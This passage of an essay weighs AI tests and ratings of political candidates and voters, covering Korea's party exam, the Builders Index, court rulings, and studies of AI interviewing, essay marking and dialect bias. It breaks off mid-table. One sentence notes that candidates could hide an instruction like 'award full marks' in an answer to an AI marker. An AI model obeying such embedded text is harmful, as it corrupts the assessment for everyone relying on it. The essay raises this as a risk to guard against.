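Lee Jun-seok's case for the exam was mainly about patronage. Members of the National Assembly and the chairs of local party branches had long controlled nominations for local councils and could use them to reward loyal followers. Lim, in *People Power Party 공개 'PPAT' Candidate Qualification Test*, recalls that struggles over nominations had divided the party's predecessors for years, and quotes a political commentator who thought a written exam could begin to replace closed-door selection. Patronage is probably the best argument for the test. Before the exam existed, a local boss had usually narrowed the choice already, so critics who say that voters should decide are comparing the test with a free choice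 that voters usually didn't have.

Kim Jae-won, one of the party's own politicians, objected that an exam didn't fit the principle of popular sovereignty even when a party used it only to recommend candidates. Ko Min-jung of the rival Democratic Party cited the philosopher Michael Sandel's complaint that meritocracy makes winners arrogant and humiliates losers. Jang Hye-young of the small Justice Party asked whether anyone would accept a school that let pupils run for class president only if they passed a test.

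A 38-year-old office worker gave Lim a more practical objection, that local councillors are busy listening to residents' complaints and getting them resolved, and shouldn't be expected to leave that work to study at a desk. This is close to Méndez's point that an exam misses what people learn from experience. The questions on party rules also reward time spent in the party, whether or not it has made anyone a better councillor. Applicants also had to pay a fee of 2.1 million won (about $1,700) for the larger councils and 1.1 million won for the local ones, which may have put off more poor candidates than the questions did.

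Lee Jun-seok published all 30 questions on the day of the exam, after accusations that the party was choosing candidates by their grades and that somebody was making money from workbooks. He said the exam covered only the video lectures and free materials on the party's website. Anyone could then judge whether the questions were fair, which Louisiana's applicants could rarely do.

It is much less clear whether the test produced better councillors. The People Power Party's wins in 12 of the 17 contests for governor and big-city mayor that June are poor evidence, because those candidates had not taken the exam and a new conservative president had taken office three weeks earlier. The party could have measured the test's predictive validity, or how well its scores predict later performance, by comparing the attendance, casework and legislation of high-scoring and low-scoring constituency councillors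 over the next four years. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

Lee Jun-seok lost the party leadership that summer, but the party kept the test, at least formally. In September, a reform committee announced that it would extend the exam to mayors, governors and members of the National Assembly, as the journalist Lee Jung-yoon reported in *The Democratic Party to Implement Candidate Qualification Exams for National Assembly Members*, a translated article whose headline names the wrong party. The committee also dropped the test's English name, the People Power Aptitude Test. When a reporter asked whether the party was distancing itself from its former leader, the committee's chairman said the change was meant to make the test's purpose clearer.

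The same committee proposed a simpler ethics test that would exclude anyone sentenced to probation or worse, even by a lower court, and anyone fined for stalking, drunk driving, sexual offences or crimes against children. These rules rely on evidence that a court has already examined, so they are harder for a party boss to manipulate than an interview about character. But candidates would miss the election even if a higher court later overturned their convictions.

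By April 2023, newspapers were reporting that the party might abolish the exam. Its new leader, Kim Gi-hyeon, called this nonsense and ordered staff to find out who had said it. Lee Jun-seok warned that without the exam the party might return to measures such as "devotion to the party", which those in power could easily use to control nominations. His concern was reasonable, but those in power could also control his exam. Lee had introduced it as party leader by changing the nomination rules, and a later leader could remove it or rewrite the questions in the same way.

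### AI interviews for would-be governors

The Democratic Party of Korea tried something closer to an AI assessor in the same election. On 8 April 2022 its nomination committee announced AI interviews for people who wanted to run for governor or big-city mayor. The committee's spokesperson, Kim Seung-won, said the party had partly introduced a method that used big data to identify each region's issues and assess how well candidates understood them (Park, *Democratic Party to Conduct Metropolitan Governor Candidate Interviews Next Week*). The committee would interview candidates from nine regions on 12 April and from the other eight on 14 April.

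The committee kept the ethical questions for itself and gave them priority. It would check people who had held senior public posts since April 2018 for favouritism, misconduct and conflicts of interest, using the standards of a law that was about to come into force. This division seems sensible, because a machine can check against a record whether a candidate for governor of Jeju knows why residents are arguing about a new airport, but it takes investigators to find out whether he once steered a contract to his cousin.

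Even choosing the issues can introduce bias. If the data came mostly from news and social media, they would contain more about housing in the provincial capital than about bus services in villages where few people post. It is unclear whether the system marked the answers or only supplied the topics, how much its results counted, and whether the party used it again. The trial took place seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what a current system could do in an interview.

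### The Builders Index

On 24 February 2026, a week before the Texas primary elections and with early voting already under way, a new nonprofit launched the Builders Index (Builders Bloc, 2026), a website that uses a language model to rate candidates without requiring them to take a test. A voter enters her home address and sees every candidate in her districts, from statewide races down to the State Board of Education. Each candidate has a composite score and a short summary of the behaviour, background and rhetoric behind it. The site labels high scorers "Builders", low scorers "Dividers" and those in the middle "Toss Ups".

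The model analyzes legislative records, public statements, news coverage and social media for evidence of constructive debate, positive leadership, collaboration between the parties, effectiveness as a legislator, and responsiveness to constituents. Personal attacks and divisive rhetoric lower the score. A formula then weights each part and adds the results.

Builders Bloc did not give the weights in its launch announcement, and they can determine which candidate scores higher. In this invented example, an abrasive, long-serving legislator runs against a polite newcomer.

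| | Equal weights | Other weights | Legislator | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive debate | 20% | 30% | 50 | 80 |
| Positive leadership | 20% | 20% | 50 | 70 |
| Collaboration between parties | 20% | 20% | 60 | 50 |
| Effectiveness as a legislator | 20% | 10% | 90 | 20 |
| Responsiveness | 20% | 20% | 60 | 70 |
| **Score with equal weights** | | | **62** | **58** |
| **Score with other weights** | | | **58** | **64** |

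Both sets of weights are reasonable, and a language model could not determine which is right even if it read every speech perfectly. The newcomer's 20 for effectiveness is also arbitrary, because she has never sat in a legislature. The designers might give her a low score, an average score, or leave effectiveness out, and each choice would treat challengers differently.

The criteria are also contestable. Voters who think both parties have something to offer see working with the other party as a virtue, but voters who consider the other party a danger to the country may see it as a betrayal. BriefGlance's *Texas Group Deploys AI to Find Political 'Builders,' Not 'Dividers'* (2026) notes that an AI might mark a principled stand as divisive. Senator Charles Sumner's 1856 speech against slavery, which ridiculed a fellow senator by name, would probably have lowered his rating on these criteria.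 A rating of conduct can favour people who are content with moderate change even if it leaves out a politician's policies.

Besides publishing scores, Builders Bloc used the same criteria to choose two Republicans and two Democrats, and spent money on their campaigns. Each had to sign a pledge to seek common ground, debate respectfully and govern for everyone, and the group may withdraw the Builder label from a candidate who breaks it. This gives politicians who want to keep the label a reason to go on behaving well, which is some of the effect that Landa and Pevnick attribute to re-election. But it also means that the group rates candidates while campaigning for some of them. Newspapers that endorse candidates are in a similar position, although their readers usually know who owns them. BriefGlance explains that American law lets this type of nonprofit engage in politics without naming its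 donors, and at the time of the launch no public records showed who had funded Builders Bloc.

Supporting two candidates from each party is weak evidence of balance. A donor who wanted business-friendly moderates, for example, could find them in both parties.

Three of the four candidates won their primaries. According to the voter guide Branch Politics, Angelia Orr won 55.8% of the vote (*Texas State Representative, District 13, Republican Primary*), Liz Campos won 77.6% (*Texas State Representative, District 119, Democratic Primary*), and Trent Ashby won 62.3% (*Texas State Senator, District 3, Republican Primary*). Builders Bloc had listed Ashby under his state House district, although he was running for the Senate. The fourth candidate, Chris Turner, had served eight terms and once led the Democrats in the Texas House. He lost to Junior Ezeonu, a 27-year-old city council member, who won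 nearly 53%.

These results can't show whether the ratings influenced anyone. All four were sitting legislators, who usually win primaries. *How a 27-year-old upstart unseated longtime Texas House Democrat Chris Turner* (KERA News, 2026) reports that Turner's defeat was the only Democratic upset in that month's Texas House primaries. It describes a surge in turnout among Democrats who were angry with the Trump administration and wanted new faces. A record of working with Republicans may not have helped much with those voters. No Republican was on the November ballot, so the primary effectively decided who would represent the district. To measure the effect of the index, someone would have to show it to randomly selected voters and compare their choices with everyone else's.

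An earlier project was more open about how uncertain such scores are. In 2024, an organisation called Builders published weekly rankings of the US Congress that combined AI analysis of social media posts, press releases and legislative records with the views of a panel of commentators from different parties. Columbia Magazine's *Finding New Solutions for Political Polarization*, in which the organisation explains the idea, describes the rankings as "debatable, not definitive". The Fulcrum's *Ranking Members of Congress* reports that Colin Allred was listed among the Builders during a bitter Senate campaign, partly because a bill he had led with three Republicans had become law, and that one panellist, Joe Lonsdale, disagreed. Publishing such disagreements shows readers that a score rests on judgement, which is harder to see when a ballot page gives only a single number.

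### What the law lets a legislature require

Courts in India and the United States have ruled in nearly opposite ways on legal bars to candidacy. The Indian state of Haryana required most candidates for village councils to have finished tenth grade. Women and members of the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, generally needed only eighth grade, and Scheduled Caste women seeking an ordinary council seat needed only fifth. Candidates also needed a working toilet at home and could not have unpaid electricity bills.

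In *Rajbala v. State of Haryana* (2015), the Supreme Court of India upheld all of these rules. The judges accepted that the schooling rule would exclude many people, but held that if a legislature may disqualify a group, the group's size doesn't matter unless hardly anyone is left to stand. They thought education gives people "the power to discriminate between right and wrong, good and bad". They also concluded that people without a toilet lacked the will rather than the money to build one, because the state helped poor families pay for it.

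This reasoning treats a school certificate as a test of both competence and character, but it justifies neither use well. The evidence from Indian constituencies doesn't show that educated legislators improve outcomes, even in schooling. A villager who left school at ten because there was no secondary school nearby knows right from wrong as well as anyone. The Court also did not consider whether a state that failed to educate people may then hold their lack of education against them, which was the question that decided the Gaston County case.

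American law is much stricter about Congress. Under the Constitution, a member of the House of Representatives must be at least 25, have been a citizen for at least seven years and live in the state that elects them. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that the House could not refuse to seat Adam Clayton Powell Jr., whom a committee had accused of misusing public money, because he met those requirements and his voters had elected him. The House can still expel a member for misconduct, but only by a two-thirds vote.

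*U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) applied the same rule to the states. Arkansas had kept long-serving members of Congress off the printed ballot, although voters could still write in their names. The Court struck this down by five votes to four, on the principle that the people should choose whom they please to govern them. The dissenters made the serious argument that the people of Arkansas had adopted the limit themselves in a referendum. A majority may want to restrict its own future choices, much as a person might hand the car keys to a friend before drinking. But the voters who later want a barred candidate may not be the ones who adopted the limit, in which case they never agreed to it.

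After these rulings, a compulsory AI test for members of Congress would need a constitutional amendment. Even an official label might be unlawful. Missouri planned to print a warning on the ballot beside the names of candidates who had not supported term limits, but the Court rejected the plan in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001), partly because it would have put those candidates at a disadvantage at the moment people voted. A private group is free to publish the same warning on a website. States have more freedom over their own offices, and many already require judges or attorneys general to be lawyers.

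### Software for measuring loyalty

Rulers can define virtue to suit themselves. On 1 July 2022, the anniversary of the founding of the Chinese Communist Party, an AI institute in Hefei announced software that it said could measure how well party members absorbed political education. The system analysed a person's facial expressions and brain waves as they sat in a booth and read party material on a screen. The institute said that 43 party members on its research team had taken lessons this way, and that the technology could strengthen their resolve to be grateful to the party and follow it. It soon deleted the announcement after people in China mocked and criticised it online.

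The institute published no evidence that the system worked. The system probably measured attention at best, so it could have misjudged a bored loyalist or an interested dissident. There is also no good evidence that the party used it to choose officials. But a loyalty test can serve a ruler even if it is inaccurate. Officials who believe that a machine can detect doubt may hide their doubts more carefully, or try not to have any, and a superior who wants to remove someone can cite a low score.

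Operators of a system that finds personal attacks in a politician's speeches could make it find criticism of the president just by changing its instructions. The Korean exam's questions about party rules were harmless, but they too rewarded something the party wanted and the public had not asked for.

### Who controls the standard

The cases differ most in what a person could do about a bad result and in who could get rid of the test.

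| Case | Who set the standard | What a candidate could do about a bad result | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean aptitude test | Party leaders | Point to flaws in the published questions | Party leaders |
| Korean AI interviews | Nomination committee | Unclear | Nomination committee |
| Builders Index | Builders Bloc | Answer it in public; the group announced no appeal | Builders Bloc |
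| Haryana's schooling rule | State legislature | Sue, without success in 2015 | State legislature |
| Chinese loyalty software | The institute, for the party | Nothing known | The institute or the party |

Of these, Haryana's rule restricted voters the most, yet ordinary people had a clearer way to end it than party members had to end the Korean exam. Villagers without a certificate could still vote for the state legislature, whose members didn't need one. This route worked in neighbouring Rajasthan, where the Congress party won the state election in December 2018 and repealed a similar schooling requirement a few weeks later. By contrast, the people whom Mississippi's literacy test excluded couldn't vote for legislators who might repeal it.

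That route would no longer be available if the test also covered the legislators who could repeal it, since all of them would have passed. A state that wanted to try an AI exam for candidates could therefore start with local offices, exempt its own legislature, and have the rule expire after two elections unless the legislature renewed it. The Korean party also examined its least powerful politicians, which was an odd choice, but the state would have a better reason to do so because it would keep repeal possible.

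Builders Bloc could make its index fairer by publishing the weights, linking every deduction to the speech or vote behind it, and printing the candidate's reply alongside. Even if it did none of this, no law would need to be repealed, because voters could ignore the index and another group could launch one that rewarded fighting hard and penalized compromise.

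## Studies of how well AI measures competence and character

An index of politicians or an exam for them is useful only if the scores reflect competence or honesty. No study seems to have compared an AI assessor's scores with how politicians later performed in office. The best evidence comes from hiring and education, where researchers have compared AI systems with human interviewers and examiners.

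### What makes a test accurate

A test is reliable if it gives the same person about the same score each time, but a reliable test can still have no predictive validity. For example, a machine could measure candidates' height very reliably, but voters couldn't use those measurements to judge the candidates' honesty.

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means scores predict nothing and 1 means they predict perfectly. A correlation of 0.3 is respectable for a hiring test. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who score in the top half on such a test will also be in the top half at work, compared with 50% of people picked at random.

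A test is biased against a group if the group's members score lower than equally capable people outside it. A lower average score doesn't prove bias, since a group that went to worse schools may really know less.

Even a fairly accurate test makes many mistakes when used to detect something rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 would-be candidates are seriously dishonest, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of the dishonest people and 90% of the honest ones.

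| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Test clears them | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 people the test flags, 98 are honest. If half the candidates were dishonest, 90% of the people the same test flagged would be dishonest. A stricter threshold helps a little. If the test flagged only 2% of honest candidates but caught only 60% of dishonest ones, it would flag about 32 people, 12 of them dishonest, and miss the other 8 dishonest candidates. An investigator could reasonably use a test like this to choose whose finances to look at first, but it makes far too many errors to decide who may stand for office.

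### AI interviews for jobs

The largest experiment on AI interviews is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Of 67,056 eligible applications, they randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and everyone who finished the interview also took a standard test of language and reasoning. Human recruiters then reviewed the interview and test results and made every hiring decision.

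Applicants in the AI group received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% in the human group. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Since offers rose by only 12%, the company does not seem to have lowered its standards to get the extra hires. The study's later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the hired workers were no less productive. The company had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the experiment.

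This is strong evidence that AI can collect useful information in an interview, but it doesn't show that AI can judge the answers. Some of the improvement in hires may have come from the language test, because recruiters gave the test more weight and the interview less when AI had conducted the interview.

The experiment also shows what could go wrong if a state used such interviews for voters. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI. In an electorate of a million, those rates would mean 70,000 faulty interviews and 50,000 ended by voters, so the state would have to offer retakes and a human alternative. But when applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of people in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group.

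*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an AI assessor, because the AI gave the scores. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs in the United States. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior their jobs were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they scored the rest of the interview.

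This result should make critics of AI assessment less confident that human judgement is safer. But a correlation twice as strong as a weak one may still be weak, and getting a job doesn't show that someone does it well. Most of the hundred largest American companies use the same AI tool, so some applicants may have found work because another employer's copy of the tool also rated them highly.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* also found that 53% fewer applicants continued when they had to record answers with no interviewer present, compared with a 20% drop for a live online interview. Many of the best-qualified applicants gave up. A suffrage exam in this format could deter many competent voters from completing it.

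In another field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), the AI found that 21% of the applicants who completed its interview showed no knowledge of at least one required skill that they had listed on their résumés. Such a check could be useful in politics, where a candidate for treasurer may claim to understand municipal bonds. But five months later, 23% of those who had passed the interview reported a new job, hardly more than the 21% of those who had failed. The study did not measure how well people performed after they were hired.

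The American government is now trying AI interviews. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the first trial would involve applicants to the Tech Force, which brings engineers from private companies into two-year government posts. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the programme had hired about 500 engineers by mid-November. Hiring managers receive a transcript of the interview and make the decision. Flanagan (2026), in *Washington's AI Interview Pilot Will Test the Machine, Not the Decision*, objects that the coverage mentions no standard for judging the transcripts, so the pilot could show that the interviews run smoothly without showing that they lead to better hires.

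A week before the pilot became public, the government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is generally not "high impact" if an official independently reviews its work. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains that agencies don't have to test such AI beforehand or monitor it for harm to particular groups. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a summary or recommendation can greatly affect who gets hired even if a human signs the decision. He is right, and a state that used AI to advise the officials who mark a suffrage exam could avoid scrutiny in the same way.

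### AI marking of essays and exams

Essay marking resembles a competence exam more closely than a job interview does, because the examiner has to judge an argument. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gave 761 psychology assignments from three British universities to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a model marked the same assignment five times, its marks barely changed. But the best correlation between a model's marks and the university's was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. In earlier studies of British psychology degrees, two human examiners' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93.

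All three models pushed marks towards the middle. When human examiners put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only about 3 points apart. On average, the models marked work that humans had placed below 50 nearly 12 points higher than the humans did, and first-class work about 12 points lower. If a suffrage exam had a pass mark of 50, a marker like this would pass many people the exam was meant to exclude.

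Averaging several models' marks didn't solve the problem, because the models often made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models' average mark was also associated with 20 of 33 surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while the human marks were associated with five. Averaging makes such associations easier to detect, but the models still seem to have given more credit for style than the human markers did.

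Giving the models the university's full marking scheme made none of them more accurate, and it made Google's considerably less accurate. So a published marking scheme would not be enough for citizens to work out how an AI had marked them. These tests date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better.

The state's choice of model would also matter a great deal. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked essays from public collections in two languages. On Brazil's 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all the models' correlations with human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Officials who wanted a smaller electorate could therefore switch to a harsher model without changing the pass mark.

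Results from Estonia are more encouraging. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested older models on about 1,500 essays from national trial exams. For ninth-grade essays, the best model's total fell within the range of two human examiners' marks 68% of the time. For final-year essays, no model tested did so more than 55% of the time, and one gave almost 5 points too many out of 27. But the human examiners weren't very consistent either. In the real final-year exam of 2024, 60% of the 96 students who appealed got a higher mark.

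Marking all the ninth-grade essays with one of the models cost about $20, which supports the idea that cost no longer rules out testing a whole electorate, at least in writing. The European Union's AI Act classifies exam marking as high-risk and requires human oversight, which would cost much more than the marking.

### Dialect and identity

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) first showed how a language model could discriminate without any mention of race. The researchers gave models the same statements in standard American English and in African American English, and the models associated the African American English versions with more negative traits. Making the models larger didn't reduce this bias, and training them on human feedback mainly taught them to avoid openly racist statements.

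The problem has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports on 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less hireable, though the difference in hireability was statistically clear in only 14. The models discriminated much more consistently when dialect indicated a writer's race than when a name did. So a court that checked an AI examiner by changing only the names on identical answers could wrongly conclude that the examiner was fair.

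Race may not be the only cause, because models also seem to respond to how prestigious a dialect is. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on how they judged possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models were hardest on Nigerian Pidgin, but when they assessed tenants they preferred standard Nigerian English to standard American English. Such a bias would be a serious fault in a voter exam, because someone can understand a tax proposal well and explain it in Pidgin.

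Developers have not found a dependable fix for dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that extra training reduced some of the bias when a model rated one text at a time, but did so less consistently when the model compared two texts, as it would when ranking candidates. They used small or older models. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), asking models to reason step by step reduced the bias in two and increased it in a third.

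Despite these findings, some AI assessors may not favour white applicants. The commercial tool that Avery and colleagues studied gave women and members of underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the human recruiters did. Testers need to measure the direction of bias in each system, ideally by giving it the same answers in several dialects before anyone's vote depends on its scores.

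Researchers have also tested how AI systems rate politicians. *Algorithmic Electability* (2026) describes an experiment in which six widely used models each rated 18 candidate profiles five times. The profiles had the same qualifications but differed in sexual orientation, gender identity and leadership style. According to *Algorithmic Electability and Democratic Representation* (2027), the abstract of a talk scheduled for January, the models often rated candidates who didn't fit conventional expectations of a leader as equally qualified but less likely to win. The gap varied a lot between models. *Artificial Judgment* (2026) found that models consistently rated LGBTQ candidates as less electable, whichever issue they campaigned on. The models also rated them as somewhat less competent, but not as worse leaders.

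The electability ratings may be accurate forecasts, since some voters are prejudiced. They could still do harm if a party used them to choose its nominees, because voters without that prejudice would never get the chance to support these candidates. The lower competence ratings are harder to justify, even though the gap was smaller, because the candidates' identity had no bearing on their competence.

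### Knowing what is right and doing it

An ethics exam might ask what a mayor should do when a builder who wants a contract offers her a free holiday. Nearly everyone knows the answer, including mayors who would accept the offer, so a correct answer does not show how a candidate would act. An AI assessment can usefully show whether a candidate recognises a conflict of interest in a complicated case, but it does not resolve Kogelmann's doubt about whether any exam can detect moral motivation.

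Employers have tried to measure honesty for decades with integrity tests. Some tests include direct questions about theft and attitudes towards it, while others use personality questions to infer dishonesty. In 2012, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 104 studies of these tests. The correlation between test scores and misconduct at work was 0.42 when workers reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when employers' records were used. One likely reason is that people who admit to stealing on a test will also admit it in a survey. Much misconduct never appears in records, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.15. Deniz Ones and colleagues, whose 1993 review had been much more favourable to the tests, disputed the new estimates.

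With a correlation of 0.15, about 55% of people who score in the better half on the test would also be in the better half for conduct. A supermarket that hires thousands of people might save money by using such a test, even though the test would reject many honest applicants. If a state used it to bar people from office, it would be wrong about a large share of those it barred, and the people still eligible would be only slightly more honest on average.

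Ethics professors know a great deal about right and wrong, so they are a good test of whether moral knowledge improves conduct. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other professors in the United States and found that they behaved no better overall. For example, 60% of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but the two groups were about equally likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal. Ethicists also voted no more often, according to voting records. A later study in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

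These studies suggest that among people who already know the basics of ethics, as candidates for office probably do, a higher score in ethics is a poor predictor of conduct. They don't show that moral knowledge is useless to someone who has none, because most professors are fairly decent people.

Current voice systems appear to miss much of the hesitation and insincerity that might make a spoken interview more revealing than a written answer. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* quotes a June 2026 study in which Martijn Bartelds and colleagues tested four leading systems. The systems approved bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices, and enrolled people whose agreement was obviously sarcastic. Engineers may fix this soon, but a system that detects nervousness could still misjudge an honest person who is nervous because her right to stand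 for office is at stake.

AI would probably be more useful for searching records than for judging character. It could compare a politician's declared interests with company registers and council votes, and point an investigator to a contract that went to a firm owned by the politician's brother. The investigator can check that finding and the politician can answer it, whereas a low integrity score is hard to check or answer.

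### Preparing for the test

Coaching helps most when people can tell what a test measures. In a 1996 experiment, George Alliger and colleagues found that coaching raised scores on an integrity test with obvious questions but had little effect on scores on a test whose purpose was disguised. A democracy can't easily use a disguised test, because citizens who fail are entitled to know why.

AI offers candidates cheap coaching, because they can rehearse with a copy of the examiner, or a very similar model, until their answers score well. Some of this is harmless, since a candidate who practises explaining how a budget works will probably come to understand it. But if she practises sounding fair-minded, she may learn only to sound that way. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that AI interviews may reward a style of communication that has nothing to do with performance.

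Candidates could also get help during the test. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates said they had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. Someone taking an exam at home could read a model's answers aloud from a second screen, so the examiner would be scoring the model's answers. The state could make people come to a supervised centre, as New York did, but that would make the exam much less convenient for parents and shift workers. Candidates may also hide an instruction to the marker in a written answer, such as "award full marks".

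Ratings of conduct have a similar problem. If a public index such as the Builders Index rewarded politicians for working with the other party, a legislator could put her name to twenty uncontroversial bills to name bridges. Her score would rise even if she handled budget disputes the same way as before, and an AI assistant could find the bills for her in a few minutes.

Designers can make an assessment harder to game by giving less weight to the behaviour that is easiest to fake. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this in an experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how they used their phones. When people knew what the rules rewarded, rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change worked better than ordinary machine-learned rules. A political index could similarly give more weight to a vote that angered a legislator's own donors than to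 a friendly speech. But designers would need to know how hard each kind of behaviour is for a politician to fake, and faking gets easier as AI tools improve.

### From hiring to politics

The findings on information gathering transfer best to epistocracy. AI interviewers can ask every candidate the same questions, produce a transcript, and check whether someone who claims to understand public finance does. These uses don't require the AI to decide who would govern well.

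Predictive validity is much harder to carry over from hiring to politics. A call centre can check whether its interviews predict who stays and how well they work, and its managers mostly agree that both matter. In politics, the nearest equivalent to staying in the job is re-election, but that reflects the judgement of the same voters whom epistocrats distrust. Economic growth depends on much more than one politician, and people disagree about whether passing many laws is good or bad.

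Agreement with human experts wouldn't be enough to show that an AI measures competence. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers barely agreed on how to rank a set of essays, with an average correlation of 0.054. When the models received sample essays with marks, their scores moved closer to the human average, but they became no better at identifying which essays the humans preferred. If a panel of economists, union leaders and former ministers disagreed that much about which politicians were competent, an AI could match the panel's average without measuring competence.

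Some measures of bad performance are less controversial, such as missing most votes or taking bribes, and researchers could at least test whether an AI score predicts those. They could score every candidate before an election, keep the scores sealed until the winners had finished their terms, and then compare the winners' scores with attendance records and court judgments. Because the scores would have no effect on the election, candidates would have no reason to change their behaviour to improve them, and none would lose the chance to stand.

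The number of available officeholders would limit what such a study could find. A researcher needs nearly 200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. If 2% of politicians were seriously dishonest, a group that size would include only about four of them, so researchers would have to study many legislatures to learn much about corruption. Once a state used the score to exclude people, candidates would prepare for the assessment, so researchers would have to keep checking whether it still worked.

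Even this study would be impossible for a suffrage exam, because voters have no attendance record or casework to check and there is no agreed record of correct votes.

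## Randomised experiments on AI advisers and voter knowledge

An AI voting adviser is easier to test than a suffrage exam. Researchers randomly assign some voters to use the adviser and the rest to use another source of information, then compare what the two groups know and how they vote. If advisers work well enough, the exam may be unnecessary.

### The argument that advisers undercut epistocracy

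In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall compares AI with the printing press. Printing made information easier to get, and Hall thinks AI will do the same for intelligence, because it can find, analyse and explain information for people. Research he cites on American newspapers found that people who got more coverage of their representatives knew more about them and voted less by party, and that those representatives worked harder.

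In *AI and democracy* (2026), Lionel Page describes a hopeful scenario in which AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. Ordinary citizens could then check a politician's claims against the evidence and what she said last year. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched an early version of this, a program called Rosie that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page adds the major condition that the AI must serve the person using it, not the company that built it.

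If Hall and Page are right, epistocracy loses much of its appeal. When anyone can get good political advice for almost nothing, the competence gap between people who would pass an exam and people who would fail it should shrink, and it becomes hard to justify excluding those who would fail.

How much the gap between voters must shrink to weaken the case for epistocracy depends on the argument for it. Brennan's competence principle sets a minimum standard. If advisers lifted nearly everyone above it, he would have little reason to exclude anybody, even if well-informed voters had gained just as much. Mill's case for extra votes rests on some people having better judgement than others, so an adviser that improved everyone's judgement equally would leave it intact.

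One reply from epistocrats is that informed people may gain most, because they know what to ask and are more likely to ask it. Stanford University notes that people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides, and Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly* makes the same point about voting advice applications, the questionnaires that match voters to parties.

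Voters may also ignore good advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an American experiment on economic misconceptions, the kind of error that Caplan studied. A chatbot changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased.

A voter who copies a chatbot's answer may be right without understanding why. This objection fits Mill's view better than Brennan's. Mill valued voting partly as an education, whereas Brennan would probably count Sally as competent for following her clever sister.

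### Four experiments

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) enrolled 1,463 California voters in October 2024 and assigned each of them one of three measures on that November's ballot. One would raise the minimum wage to $18 an hour, one would let local governments extend rent control, and one would increase penalties for some drug and theft offences. Half the participants got the state's official voter guide on screen. The other half got BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on a small OpenAI model and drew its answers from the same guide, so the groups differed only in how they got the facts. Participants took a five-question quiz with their source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

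Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 British residents to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Some used a chatbot and others used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements on all four topics before and after, so the two topics each person hadn't researched served as a control.

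Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and her colleagues tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application on nearly 2,900 people under 35 with no party affiliation. The chatbot asked which issues they cared about and told them where the parties stood, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. The results appeared in PNAS in December 2025, and Macdonald (2026) describes them for the university.

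The fourth experiment, the earlier trial behind the VoteMate project at Stanford, involved 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. They used either their preferred source of election information or a chatbot built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia.

| Experiment | Effect on knowledge |
|---|---|
| BallotBot | In-depth questions: 76% correct with the guide, 89% with the chatbot. Basic questions: about 82% with either |
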